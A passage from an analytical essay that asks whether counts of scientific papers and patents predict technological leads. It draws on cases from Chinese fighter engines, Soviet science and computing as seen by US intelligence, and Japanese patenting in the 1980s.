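The trouble with engines is the strongest evidence in the Chinese case. China spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 on an engine for its combat aircraft, and one of the advanced engines exploded in a ground test in 2015. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s on display flew with Russian engines. In a later article in The Diplomat, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis explain that a nearly adequate engine is not enough, because a failure probability of 0.1 percent is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine.

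Some of the other evidence is thinner. They infer mainly from China's lag in engines, airframe and flight-control software that its radar and data-fusion software must also be behind, although a country that is bad at metallurgy can still be good at writing software. They put the J-20's cost advantage over the F-22 at 14 to 20 percent, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million against $143 million, work out at 16 to 30 percent.

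A larger difficulty is that Germany started further ahead than China. Germany in 1906 had Krupp's steel and an excellent chemical industry, both of which helped its navy. China in the 1990s had experience only with Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s, and may have taken longer because it had further to go. Gilli and Gilli's Japanese example addresses this better than the German comparison, though they make little of it. Japan relied mostly on British-built warships in 1905 and commissioned battleships faster and heavier than Britain's by 1912–13. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan was rich, led the world in much high technology and had worked with the Americans on weapons for decades. Its F-2 fighter was still no better than the American F-16C it was based on, and cost at least twice as much to produce. Since both cases involve the same country, complexity looks like a better explanation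 than backwardness.

Publication counts reflect only the knowledge that someone could write down and was allowed to print. If the hard part of making a jet engine depends on knowledge that is unwritten or secret, a country could write most of the world's best papers on jet engines and still buy engines from Russia.

A paper can indicate that its authors have practical know-how even if it doesn't convey that know-how to readers. People who publish good work on turbine blades have usually tested some, and they train students who test more. Papers should be most reliable as a sign of know-how when the people who publish also build, and least reliable when the builders work for a company that publishes nothing.

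Countries also accumulate know-how. China's J-20s appeared with Chinese engines at the 2021 Zhuhai show, three years after they were displayed there with Russian ones. The US Defense Department wrote that year that China stood "at, or near, the frontier of numerous advanced technologies". MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) repeats that judgement while noting how hard advanced technologies are to copy. China has also become a leading producer of batteries and nuclear power, neither of which is simple to make. This progress is compatible with Gilli and Gilli's claim that China can't skip the trial and error, since they say they don't think it is destined to fail. But if a country that keeps trying eventually succeeds, a measure of effort is useful, even though it doesn't show whether the country has succeeded yet.

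### Beckley on gross and net resources

Michael Beckley's *The Power of Nations*, published in the journal International Security in 2018, is about measuring national power, not about papers or patents. Beckley objects to adding up a country's resources, such as gross domestic product (GDP) or military spending, because those totals include what it must spend to feed, police and protect its people. A poor, populous country spends most of what it has on that, and Beckley argues that power depends on what is left over to use against a rival. China had the world's largest economy for much of the nineteenth century, and Britain still defeated it.

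Nobody publishes a figure for what is left over, so Beckley uses a rough substitute. He multiplies GDP, which stands for size, by GDP per person, which stands for efficiency. With *Y* for GDP and *N* for population:

$$\text{net resources} \approx Y \times \frac{Y}{N} = \frac{Y^2}{N}$$

If two countries have the same GDP and one has four times as many people, the more populous one gets a quarter of the other's score. It would need twice the other's GDP to match it, because the score rises with the square of GDP. Beckley reports that this measure predicts the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over two centuries better than gross measures do. Pomeroy and Beckley debated the approach a year later in *Correspondence* (2019), published in the same journal.

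The same reasoning carries over to papers easily enough. Put a country's papers in place of its GDP, and the score is papers multiplied by papers per person. On the National Science Board's shares for 2024, 31 percent against 12, China leads the United States by about 2.6 to 1. It also has roughly four times as many people, so the adjusted ratio is:

$$\frac{(31/12)^2}{4} \approx 1.7$$

Dividing by population shrinks China's lead but doesn't eliminate it. Dividing by the number of researchers would shrink it less, since China has about four times as many people as the United States but fewer than four times as many researchers.

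One could also measure efficiency by quality, multiplying a country's number of highly cited papers by the fraction of its papers that are highly cited. A country with 130 highly cited papers out of 1,300 would score 13, while one with 120 out of 600 would score 24 and move well ahead. This correction would have lowered China's score sharply when its papers drew few citations. It has less effect now, because Wagner and colleagues find about the same fraction of Chinese and American papers in the world's top 1 percent. Attributing China's current research lead to volume alone therefore requires a different argument, perhaps the one about home citations.

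The analogy with GDP is also weaker than the algebra makes it look. Beckley subtracts people's upkeep from GDP because people consume part of it. A thousand dull papers from provincial universities waste money and reviewers' time, but they don't make the hundred good ones from Beijing any less valuable.

And for some purposes size really is an advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A runs 1,000 research projects, each with a 0.2 percent chance of a breakthrough, and country B runs 250 projects, each with a 0.4 percent chance. A can expect two breakthroughs and B one. Multiplying expected breakthroughs by the success rate, in Beckley's manner, gives both countries the same score. But the chance of at least one breakthrough is 86 percent for A and 63 percent for B:

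$$1 - 0.998^{1000} \approx 0.86 \qquad 1 - 0.996^{250} \approx 0.63$$

If the first country to find a new battery chemistry gets most of the reward, country A is in the better position, even if its research is wasteful. Its advantage is smaller if its projects all duplicate one another, which can happen when a ministry tells every university to work on the same thing.

Scale is also why some American defence analysts distrust comparisons with the Cold War. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observed that the Soviet Union never matched American technology and warned that China, whose technological capabilities were growing as fast as its economic power, might do so (CNAS 2019).

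### Where the two views part

Much of the quarrel over counts comes down to four questions, and the historical cases bear on each of them.

Sceptics expect secrecy to keep the best military and industrial research out of the journals. Defenders can reply that secret programmes hire from open ones and tend to leave public traces, such as a 2018 Chinese paper that described a hypersonic design. If the sceptics are right, counts should predict leads less accurately in submarines and jet engines than in solar cells.

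ASPI's case for early warning assumes that enough research becomes products in the country where it was done. Ding estimates that rich countries get most of their productivity gains from foreign knowledge, which suggests that much research is used elsewhere. Gilli and Gilli would expect research to be hard to use abroad for complex weapons and easier for simple goods. A country's own papers might therefore matter most in complex technologies, where papers convey the least of the knowledge needed.

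Beckley's formula, citation thresholds and Ding's tally of universities are all attempts to weight counts more sensibly. They can prevent some false alarms by lowering totals that are too high, but they cannot prevent misses, because weighting cannot add papers that were never published.

Uncertainty about how long research takes to produce results is a problem for both sides. Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, points out that Ding's theory allows decades between the appearance of a technology and its effect on growth, and offers no way to tell in advance which technologies will spread everywhere. Without a deadline, the sceptics' claim is as hard to refute as ASPI's. Gilli and Gilli report that the F-22 and the J-20 each took about twenty years from the start of the project to service. ASPI's researchers allow another twenty for a developing country to build world-class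 research. If the research has to come first, a government could wait forty years to find out whether its rival's early papers led to any capability.

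## Soviet science and technology, 1950s to 1980s

Soviet technology is hard to judge from published research because much of the engineering was secret and factories were poor at turning research into products. The journals could therefore hide a real lead or suggest one that did not exist. American intelligence agencies tried for four decades to work out which was true in each field, and the government has since declassified many of their reports. Their analysts read journals, counted graduates and institutes, and took captured equipment apart, but they rarely counted papers as ASPI does now. Their record therefore shows how well open literature and measures of effort predicted Soviet capability, but it is only indirect evidence of how well a formal publication count would have done.

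### What Western analysts could read

*Soviet Science and Technology* surveyed the evidence available in the mid-1950s. Abraham Sinkov, who worked for the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking service, wrote the paper while studying at the National War College. Between 1950 and 1954 American analysts obtained 86 Soviet periodicals, some with gaps, and the number of volumes arriving each year rose from 180 in 1950 to 240 in 1953. The journals were hard for Western scientists to read because few of them knew Russian and Soviet editors had stopped printing abstracts in English and French.

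Soviet officials checked everything before it went to press, and they classified far more than American officials did. Sinkov still thought highly of the research journals, because an analyst can use a paper to learn who works in a field, how difficult their problem is and what equipment they have. He trusted official statistics much less, because the authorities preferred to publish percentage changes instead of totals and sometimes gave the planned figure instead of the actual one.

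The US Air Force's technical intelligence centre reviewed more than 800 Slavic publications on geophysics from 1946 to 1952, at least in abstract. It judged Soviet work comparable to American work, and more active than many people in the United States had realised. In automatic control and computing machinery, the centre thought Russian designers had a better theoretical basis than was usual in Britain or the United States. Both findings concerned science, and to learn about Soviet machines, analysts needed to examine actual equipment. The best source was equipment captured in Korea, and the Americans offered $100,000 to any pilot who would fly them a MiG-15 fighter. Other Soviet products appeared at trade fairs in cities such as Milan and Bangkok, but the samples were few and often several years old. Defectors were of limited help because most had worked on one component of a project and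 knew little about the rest.

Sinkov concluded that Soviet scientists had more or less caught up with the West in mathematics, physics, chemistry, astronomy and meteorology, but he found the evidence on technology contradictory. He also used the literature to argue against the common practice of judging Soviet science from politics alone. The American science administrator Vannevar Bush had written that no true fundamental science could flourish for long under a dictatorship, but the journals gave little support to that view outside a few fields such as genetics, which the Soviet government had let the charlatan Trofim Lysenko wreck.

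According to the CIA's *A Study of Soviet Science* (1985), a Soviet scientific article still had to pass several committees, a Communist Party censor and another censor who looked for military information. Authors cut their own drafts heavily before submitting them. The system also kept Soviet research from other Soviet researchers, some of whom asked American colleagues for copies of Soviet papers. One American who chaired an international conference in the Soviet Union could not get the proceedings printed there because the host institute's five-year plan did not allot enough paper.

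A national count of Soviet papers would have covered only the research that censors allowed to be published. Censors held back more in some fields than in others, so comparing Soviet astronomy with Soviet rocketry by paper totals would have been useless.

Secrecy may have kept less of the strongest Soviet research out of publication counts than sceptics usually assume. *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander, 1982), a RAND report for the US National Academy of Sciences, says that good scientists often avoided military research because it made publication difficult and foreign travel almost impossible. Some Soviet scientists also thought that secrecy made it easier to hide poor work and weak colleagues, though Alexander's sources did not all agree about this. Scientists who did take military money sometimes disguised its source, or sent their papers to journals whose editors didn't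 know the censorship rules for their speciality.

### The 1959 forecasts

In July 1959, less than two years after the first Soviet satellite, the CIA, the armed services and other American agencies issued a joint ten-year forecast, the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Science and Technology*. Its main indicators were the number of scientific and technical graduates, research spending, and the number and quality of institutes. The table gives its estimates of employed graduates, in thousands.

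| Field | USSR, 1959 | US, 1959 | USSR, 1964 (forecast) | US, 1964 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 976 | 522 | 1,422 | 638 |
| Agriculture | 239 | 167 | 331 | 187 |
| Medicine | 399 | 461 | 468 | 500 |
| Physical sciences | 112 | 201 | 136 | 297 |
| Biological sciences | 22 | 87 | 24 | 117 |
| Total | 1,748 | 1,438 | 2,381 | 1,739 |

By the totals, the Soviet Union was about 20 percent ahead in 1959 and more than a third ahead by 1964. But excluding engineers and agricultural experts, the United States led in 1959 by 749,000 to 533,000. The analysts knew that many Soviet engineers did jobs that Americans gave to business graduates or to foremen without degrees. They judged the Soviet workforce as a whole still less capable than the American one, but expected its quality to be roughly comparable by 1964.

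Estimates put Soviet research spending at 40 billion roubles or more, twice the level of 1953. That was about 2.5 percent of national product, roughly the same share as in the United States, but the Soviet economy was only about 40 percent as large. About two-thirds of the Soviet effort had a military or related purpose, which helped explain how the Soviet Union could match American results in a few fields while spending less overall.

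The CIA and its partners correctly expected the Soviet Union to put a person in space within a few years and to try to do so before the United States. Yuri Gagarin flew in April 1961. They also appear to have been right that Soviet industrial technology would stay generally behind the West's for the whole decade, judging by the CIA's 1969 comparison of Soviet and Western industry, which Ding cites.

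The more specific industrial forecasts did worse. The estimate put Soviet nuclear generating capacity at 2,000 megawatts by 1963, but the first large civilian reactors, at Beloyarsk and Novovoronezh, did not start up until 1964, and together they provided a small fraction of that capacity. The analysts also thought that automation would probably spread widely through Soviet industry within ten years, but in 1985 the CIA still expected a shortage of automation equipment to hold back the modernisation of Soviet factories. Other predictions are too vague to score. For example, the analysts wrote that the Soviet Union "may achieve world leadership in many scientific areas", but did not list the areas or define leadership.

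The agencies were right about spaceflight because they had already seen Soviet rockets work. Figures on graduates and budgets added little to that evidence. When judging whether growing research would change ordinary factories, the agencies were cautious about industry as a whole but too optimistic about particular technologies.

### Research as a warning of surprises

In October 1978 the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, held a dinner to discuss the already familiar gap between Soviet science and Soviet products. The agency's academic coordinator called the subject a paradox in the invitation, *DCI Discussion/Dinner on Soviet Science and Technology Lags* (1978). The CIA's fullest public treatment of the problem was its 1985 study of Soviet science. The study was a public version of a National Intelligence Estimate, as shown by the title of the memo that Herbert Meyer of the National Intelligence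 Council circulated with a draft, *Unclassified Version of NIE on "The Future of Soviet Science"* (1985).

Much as ASPI does now, the CIA looked to research for the first signs of new approaches to defence and the economy, and so for warning of surprises. But it relied on scientists instead of counts. Between November 1984 and May 1985, interviewers spoke to nearly 100 American scientists in about ten fields of physical science. Some had visited Soviet colleagues, and others knew them from conferences or through their papers. The CIA then compared the answers with information from Soviet scientists, some of whom, according to Meyer's draft, had emigrated.

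The Americans rated the best Soviet theorists across the physical sciences as equal to any in the West. Soviet experimental work was generally weaker because their equipment was worse. In some institutes, half the staff were technicians who built and repaired instruments that American laboratories could mostly buy. Soviet scientists were often first with an idea but fell behind as others developed it. For example, they were the first to notice that short pulses of light change the properties of certain materials within nanoseconds (billionths of a second), which they attributed to a phase transition. Americans with equipment that could resolve picoseconds (trillionths of a second) later showed that the material was melting and resolidifying.

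Getting an idea into a factory was harder still. An idea needed approval from the laboratory, the institute, the academy and a state committee before a ministry would order a factory to use it. Factory managers often ignored the order because installing a new process could make them miss the current production quota. The government had created joint associations of laboratories and factories to overcome this, but the CIA judged that after 15 years they had failed. By 1985 the government had begun to let managers temporarily lower their quotas after adopting something new.

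This supports Ding's point about diffusion, but it also shows a weakness in the study as a warning system. American physicists were well placed to notice new theories but not new missiles. The interviews dealt mainly with institutes of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and all the Soviet academies together employed only about a tenth of the country's scientific workers. Alexander reports that more than 90 percent of Soviet applied research and development took place in industry.

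The study uses publication trends once. Soviet papers in molecular biology had increased greatly over five years, which the analysts took as a sign of heavy investment. They also noted that some institutes published much more after obtaining Western instruments. American scientists still rated most Soviet molecular biology well below the Western standard. This suggests that publication counts can indicate where money and equipment are going, even when the work is not yet very good.

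Alexander explains why the Soviet Union could build formidable weapons despite all this. Soviet suppliers were unreliable and the military insisted on getting what designers had promised, so designers preferred parts they knew they could get. American engineers who examined the SA-6 anti-aircraft missile called its engine "unbelievably simple but effective". It had no pumps, sensors or fuel control system, and it performed less well outside the speeds and altitudes it was optimised for. The missile also shared components with other Soviet missiles spanning more than ten years. When supplies ran short, a powerful commission could force factories to put military orders first.

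No paper count would have predicted an effective weapon of this type, because building one doesn't require a lead in research. Alexander thought exceptions were becoming more common. One was the T-64 tank of the late 1960s, which had a new engine, armour and fire-control system, and an automatic loader. As weapons became more complex, designers needed more help from civilian scientists, so open research may have become a somewhat better guide to military technology than in the 1950s.

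### The computer lag

The CIA could date the Soviet lag most precisely in computing. Its *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) matched Soviet civilian products with American ones that did the same job and compared their dates of first delivery. The first five rows and the last row of the table come mainly from that method. The software figure is a broader judgement.

| Technology | American lead in years |
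|---|---|
| Internal memory chips | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 |
| Mainframes | 7–8 |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 |
| Large software systems | 5–10 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 |

The supercomputer figure is a minimum, because an American customer received the first Cray-1 in 1976 and the CIA did not expect a Soviet equivalent before 1985. In its summary, the agency put the overall lead in high-performance magnetic storage at more than ten years. Magnetic tape was further behind than disks. According to open Soviet-bloc literature, the bloc's best tape drives matched equipment that IBM had first released 18 years earlier. Even Bulgaria was ahead of the Soviet Union in disks. It began making a 200-megabyte drive in small numbers about four years before the Soviet version appeared.

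Soviet copying made these comparisons unusually straightforward. The Ryad mainframes followed IBM designs, and two of the main Soviet minicomputers could run unmodified software from the American company Digital Equipment Corporation. But a copy always arrives after the original, so the method would be less informative about a country that designed its own machines. The Elbrus, a large Soviet multiprocessor, was closer to an original design, and the analysts had to judge it by its performance and by how many processors the delivered machines had.

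First delivery dates also overstate a country's technological level if its factories can make only a few units. The CIA thought that accounting for quantity and quality would add several years to most of its estimates of the Soviet lag, and about four years to the one for mainframes. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the analysts suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. One Soviet plan called for 1,000 minicomputers of the main series a year by 1982, at a time when Digital had almost 100,000 comparable machines in use.

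The Soviet Union bought a complete plant from Japan to make plated-wire memory, which resists radiation and keeps its data without power. The plant opened in Yerevan in December 1976, the same year the Japanese company stopped making the product. It could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, less than 5 percent of capacity. The cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese machinery. Gilli and Gilli have this kind of obstacle in mind, although the plant lacked good metal more than unwritten knowledge.

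The CIA's *Long-Range Capabilities of the Soviet Union in Major Scientific Fields 1957-67* (1959) placed Soviet digital computers at the American level of 1952, about six years behind, and predicted that Soviet capabilities would probably be comparable to American ones by 1967. The CIA also expected the Soviet Union to overcome its lag in miniaturised electronics by 1960, and thought it might be ahead by 1967. It based its optimism about Soviet electronics in general on the high priority of the field, the rate at which the country was training scientists and engineers, and its spending on research. In 1985, however, the mainframe lag was seven or eight years, and the CIA expected the American lead in all the major computer technologies to grow further by 1986.

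The fear of a Soviet technological lead is the clearest false alarm in the American record. The indicators behind it measured effort by engineers trained and money spent, rather than by papers published. The Soviet Union did make that effort, and it made real progress in computing, but the United States and Japan progressed faster.

Soviet strength in mathematics made it easier to overestimate Soviet technology. In 1959 the CIA rated Soviet pure and applied mathematics as exceptionally strong, and reported that every Soviet engineering student received about 500 hours of mathematics teaching. Americans interviewed for a 1985 study still thought Soviet researchers were better trained in mathematics than American researchers. But those Soviet researchers were using the BESM-6, a computer designed in the 1960s that the CIA compared to a widely used American personal computer.

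Poor computers may even have contributed to some of the elegant theory in Soviet journals. Soviet physicists often found exact mathematical solutions to problems that Americans solved by computer, and the CIA thought that the lack of good machines had forced them to do so. A count of papers in mathematics or theoretical physics would have correctly indicated Soviet strength in those subjects but would have been badly misleading about Soviet computing.

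Open literature on the machines themselves was more useful, if read skeptically. Soviet publications often gave the SM-4 minicomputer a speed of 800,000 operations per second, but others gave 215,000, which the CIA found more realistic. Soviet publications mentioned the Elbrus-2 by 1977 and said that it would exceed 100 million operations per second, but in September 1983 a Soviet scientist said that nobody had yet produced one. Dated catalogue entries were better evidence than articles about future machines. Soviet catalogues and articles let analysts identify more than 50 types of random-access memory chip, and the literature indicated a longer lag in read-only memory.

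The lag also did less military damage than one might expect from the table. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for important projects that needed only a few. Soviet engineers put three computers on each intercontinental missile so that it could survive a computer failure. Individual computers did fail in test flights, but no test mission failed because of the onboard system. The shortage mattered more for missile defence and large command networks, which needed a lot of fast computing, and for ordinary industry, which needed a lot of computers.

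### Papers and inventor's certificates

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union was among the world's largest producers of scientific papers. Its count of inventions looked even better. The state was issuing tens of thousands of inventor's certificates a year, a number on the same scale as American patent grants.

The Soviet state usually rewarded an invention with an inventor's certificate, which named the inventor and brought a payment that depended largely on how much money the invention saved. But the right to use the invention belonged to the state, and any Soviet enterprise could use it without asking the inventor or paying for a licence. The law also offered ordinary patents, which mostly went to foreigners.

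Soviet examiners checked whether an invention was new, so inventors' certificates have some value as evidence, but counts of them can't be added to or compared with counts of patents. The cost of a patent discourages Western companies from patenting everything. Soviet inventors had no competitors to exclude and no fees to weigh against future profits, and they could earn a bonus. Institutes also had reasons to report many inventions to the officials above them. A certificate showed that an examiner had accepted an idea, but not that a factory would use it, and the CIA's account of factory managers suggests that many factories would not.

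Counting only inventions that owners also protected abroad, as Schmid's correction for family size roughly does, would have produced a very different picture. Soviet inventors received at most a few hundred American patents a year. That figure understates Soviet invention, since the state had few products to sell in the United States and kept many inventions secret. For civilian technology, it was still a much better guide than the domestic total of certificates, which wrongly suggested a lead in production.

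### Sputnik, the tokamak, stealth and fission

The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik on 4 October 1957 astonished most Americans, although Soviet scientists had said publicly that they intended to launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. A Soviet magazine for radio amateurs had printed the satellite's transmission frequencies that summer. In 1956 F. J. Krieger of RAND had compiled a volume of Soviet writing on spaceflight, *A Casebook on Soviet Astronautics*. The Air Force survey that Sinkov describes had covered Soviet research on the upper atmosphere and found Soviet geophysics as a whole at about the American level.

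Soviet engineers could not publish the design or thrust of the rocket that launched Sputnik. A count of geophysics papers would have shown the United States and the Soviet Union as roughly equal, and would not have predicted that the Soviet Union was about to put the first object into orbit, although Soviet scientists' announcements gave fair warning. Censors applied much the same restrictions afterwards. Soviet scientists shared a good deal of general information from the International Geophysical Year, but according to the CIA they withheld measurements of gravity and the earth's magnetic field that would have had military value.

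The tokamak is the best match between published research and a Soviet technological lead. It is a ring-shaped device that uses magnetic fields to hold gas hot enough for nuclear fusion. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported temperatures far above those achieved in comparable Western devices, and many Western physicists doubted them. In 1969 a British team from the Culham laboratory took its own laser equipment to Moscow, measured the gas temperature and confirmed the result. N. J. Peacock and his British and Soviet co-authors published the measurements in *Nature* that year. American laboratories soon began building tokamaks.

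American intelligence was broadly right about Soviet fusion research early on. In a 1959 national estimate, analysts called the research "very impressive" and thought it could produce limited results at any time. By the 1960s fusion research was published openly, and the people who wrote the papers also built the machines. The Soviet Union did not keep its lead. By 1985 the CIA listed the tokamak among ideas that began in the Soviet Union and were developed further in the West, and judged that Soviet fusion experiments were no longer keeping pace.

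A Soviet publication helped the United States develop stealth aircraft. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a book on how edges scatter electromagnetic waves. His method made it possible to calculate how much radar energy an object of a given shape would reflect. The US Air Force had the book translated in 1971, and a few years later Denys Overholser, a mathematician at the American aircraft company Lockheed, used it to write a program for designing aircraft that radar could hardly detect. This led to the F-117 stealth aircraft, which first flew in 1981. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret projects division, tells the story in his memoir *Skunk Works*.

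Soviet designers had the theory in Pyotr Ufimtsev's *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (1962), in Russian, before Lockheed used it to design stealth aircraft, but they built nothing comparable. The book was strong evidence that such an aircraft could be built, but it did not show which country would build one, and it wrongly suggested a coming Soviet lead. The censors who approved it evidently saw no military use for it, and the Soviet Union may have had none without the computers and aircraft programme that Lockheed had.

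The last case comes from the war years, and the analyst was Soviet. Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. While serving in the air force in 1942, he looked through foreign journals for reactions to that discovery and found that papers on fission had almost vanished. The well-known American and British specialists had stopped publishing on the subject. Flyorov inferred that their work had become secret because they were trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. David Holloway describes the letter in his history *Stalin and the Bomb*. It was not Stalin's only warning, since Soviet spies had reported on the British bomb project the year before.

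The number of published papers on nuclear fission fell towards zero in 1942 while the United States was moving ahead of every other country, so the count failed completely as an indicator of the American lead. Flyorov drew the right conclusion from the same journals because he knew which physicists should have been publishing in them.

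## Japan in the 1980s

Japan's technology is easier to judge from patents than the Soviet Union's. Japanese companies sold their cameras, cars and televisions abroad, so anyone could compare them with American ones. To protect those sales, the companies took out thousands of US patents a year under the same rules as their American rivals. Little of the work was secret. *The Science and Technology Resources of Japan* (Papadakis 1988), a statistical profile for the National Science Foundation, puts defence at just under 1 percent of Japanese research spending in 1985, against 30 percent in the United States. If patents can reveal a technological lead anywhere, they should have done so in Japan. By the late 1980s most people agreed that Japan was strong, but they disagreed about whether its growing share of patents, many of them highly cited, meant that it would take the lead and keep it.

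### What Narin and Frame found

The best-known count appeared in *The Growth of Japanese Science and Technology*, a paper Francis Narin and J. Davidson Frame published in *Science* in August 1989. Narin's firm did much of the Foundation's counting. He and Frame looked at Japan's share of US patents, how often later patents cited the Japanese ones, and Japan's scientific papers and their citations.

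Japan's share of US patents was rising by one percentage point a year. According to Papadakis, it went from 4 percent in 1970 to 19 percent in 1986. By 1984 Japanese inventors were receiving more US patents than British, French and West German inventors combined, and other patents cited theirs more often than any other country's. Japanese science looked weaker. Narin and Frame put the yearly rise in Japanese papers at 0.5 percent and found that their citation rates were "barely average".

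They concluded that Japan was a "technological powerhouse" whose science was expanding but much less powerful. This conclusion describes Japan in the 1980s, without placing it ahead of the United States or predicting that it would get ahead.

Japan still trailed the United States in total US patents but was catching up fast. *High-Technology Competitiveness* (1992), by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, reports that American inventors received 5.2 US patents for every Japanese one in 1980, 3.1 in 1985 and 2.5 in 1989. Company rankings looked more alarming than the national totals. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japanese Firms Rank Highest in US Patents* (1991), the five companies with the most US patents in 1990 were all Japanese, but American inventors still received 53 percent of the total.

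The citation figures need some care too. GAO gives an index for 1975 to 1988:

$$\text{citation index} = \frac{\text{country's share of the most-cited tenth of US patents}}{\text{country's share of all US patents}}$$

On an index comparing each country's share of the most-cited tenth of US patents with its share of all US patents, Japan scored 1.35, the United States 1.05, West Germany 0.72 and the Soviet Union 0.24. Japan received 18 percent of US patents in 1985, so its score implies about 24 percent of the most-cited tenth. The United States received 55 percent, which implies about 58 percent of the most-cited tenth. These estimates are rough because the index is an average over 14 years. A Japanese patent was therefore more likely to be highly cited, but American inventors held more than twice as many highly cited patents.

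Papadakis adds that Japan had 45 percent more patents in the top 1 percent than expected from its patent total. She took that figure from a study Narin co-wrote, and GAO took its index from the Foundation. The three publications probably rest on the same count, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among independent counts would be.

### One claim per patent

A patent lists one or more claims, each of which asserts a separate invention that the owner wants to protect. Two countries can have the same number of claims but very different numbers of patents if one puts more claims in each patent. Sakakibara and Branstetter explain in *Do stronger patents induce more innovation?* how Japanese law encouraged companies to split their inventions across many patents.

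Before 1976 a Japanese patent could contain only one claim. An amendment that year let companies add dependent claims, which set out technical ways of carrying out the main one, but most patents hardly changed. Each claim was also narrow, under what critics called the sashimi system. If a new material worked with anything from 10 to 50 percent of some ingredient, an American patent could cover the whole range, while a Japanese one covered only the percentage the inventor had used.

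The American company Fusion Systems invented a microwave lamp in 1974 and had filed 20 patents on it in Japan by 1983, which might have been enough in the United States. Its competitor Mitsubishi Electric filed 139 patents on closely related technology, covering what Fusion's patents had left open. Fusion complained to the US government, which pressed Japan to change the law, and from January 1988 companies could put several independent claims into one Japanese patent.

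Domestic patent totals from this period are a poor measure of whether Japan or the United States was more inventive. In 1989 Japanese applicants filed 317,609 applications at home, nearly four times the 82,956 that American applicants filed in the United States (Mowery and Teece 1992, in *The Changing Place of Japan in the Global Scientific and Technological Enterprise*). Papadakis attributes part of the gap to Japanese laboratories using the number of applications to measure their own productivity.

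US patent counts avoid most, but not all, of this problem. GAO notes that Japanese companies still tended to include only one claim per patent when they filed in the United States. American companies' patents usually had several. In a 1994 paper, Frame and Xuesong Tong counted the claims in US patents instead of the patents themselves, and Japan's growth looked much smaller.

Japan's share of US patents rose from 9 percent in 1975 to 19 percent in 1986. If every Japanese patent had made one claim and every other patent two, Japan's share of claims would have risen from 4.7 percent to 10.5 percent, an increase of about six points instead of ten. Counting claims instead of patents would then roughly halve Japan's share in both years, but that share would still more than double over the period.

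After the 1988 reform, the growth of Japanese patent applications slowed, and in electricity, physics and chemistry the number fell. By 1993 the average patent had 3.77 claims. One patent of that size cost about 2.5 million yen over its lifetime, against 8.1 million for the same claims filed separately, so companies had a good reason to combine them. Sakakibara and Branstetter studied 307 Japanese firms and found no sign that the reform had changed their research spending or inventive output. Someone watching only the number of domestic applications could have mistaken the combining of claims for a slowdown in invention.

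Mowery and Teece also question the citation evidence. Japanese companies may have sought US patents only for their most important advances, in which case the index compared Japan's best patents with all American ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because British and German companies were also filing abroad and their patents scored below average. But the Japanese do seem to have been more selective. In 1989 they filed about one application in the United States for every ten at home, while West Germans filed about three. Some of that difference arises because the Japanese split inventions into several applications at home, and I doubt anyone can separate the two effects from these totals.

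### Experts and auditors

In 1986 *Fortune* magazine tried to judge Japan without relying on patents. It asked ten scholars, executives, officials and foundation leaders in each of four fields to rate research and development on a scale of 1 to 10. *Japan's Unique Capability to Innovate* (Kodama 1992) reprints the scores.

| Field | Japan | United States | Japan's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optoelectronics | 9.5 | 7.8 | +1.7 |
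| Advanced materials | 6.3 | 7.7 | −1.4 |
| Computers, chips and factory automation | 7.3 | 9.9 | −2.6 |
| Life sciences | 5.7 | 8.9 | −3.2 |

In *Fortune*'s expert ratings, Western Europe and the Soviet Union scored below both the United States and Japan in every field, and Japan led only in optoelectronics, which combines light and electronics in products such as optical fibre systems. But a year later, a National Academy of Engineering study rated Japan superior to the United States in 25 of 34 "critical" technologies (Branstetter and Nakamura, 2003, *Is Japan's Innovative Capacity in Decline?*). The two lists of technologies differed, and *Fortune* put computers and factory automation, where the two countries had quite different strengths, into a single category. Even so, asking experts did not settle which country led.

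Some American experts began studying Japanese technology late. In *Technology Assessment in the U.S.-Japan Context*, the founder of JTEC, an American programme for assessing Japanese technology, recalls that a Japanese colleague scolded him in 1984 because Americans ignored even the Japanese technical journals printed in English.

The GAO compared the main indicators in 1992 and found that they gave conflicting results. Patents and surveys of experts showed strong Japanese gains. The United States still had a large lead in papers, although its size depended on the database. In 1982 American papers outnumbered Japanese ones by about five to one in the Science Citation Index. According to Papadakis, the ratio was 2.6 to one in the Mitsubishi Research Institute's database, which covered more engineering and more journals in languages other than English.

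Trade figures were also inconsistent. For 1986, one official measure of American trade in high technology showed a deficit of $0.7 billion, and another, which used a narrower list of products, showed a surplus of $15.6 billion. American companies received $2.6 billion in royalties and licence fees from Japan in 1989 and paid $490 million, but royalties can come from agreements signed many years earlier, so the gap may not reflect a current lead. Mowery and Teece report that in 1984, counting only new contracts, Japan sold 1.76 times as much technology to the world as it bought.

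Mowery, Teece and Kodama contributed to a National Research Council volume on Japan's growing technological capability. They thought that no single indicator was definitive, but that the indicators together suggested Japanese firms had moved from borrowing technology to working at its frontier. This was a fair summary of the evidence, though it did not settle how soon the frontier would move.

### Where Japan was ahead

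The next table compares shares of US patents, from Papadakis, with the position in products around 1990.

| Technology | Japan, 1975 | Japan, 1986 | United States, 1986 | Ahead in products | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal combustion engines | 17% | 44% | 28% | Japan, in cars | Match |
| Robots | 20% | 29% | 50% | Japan | Miss |
| Metalworking machine tools | 8% | 17% | 51% | Japan | Miss |
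| Telecommunications | 14% | 26% | 52% | United States | Match |
| Programmable computers | 5% | 19% | 69% | United States | Match |
| Jet engines | 4% | 9% | 60% | United States | Match |

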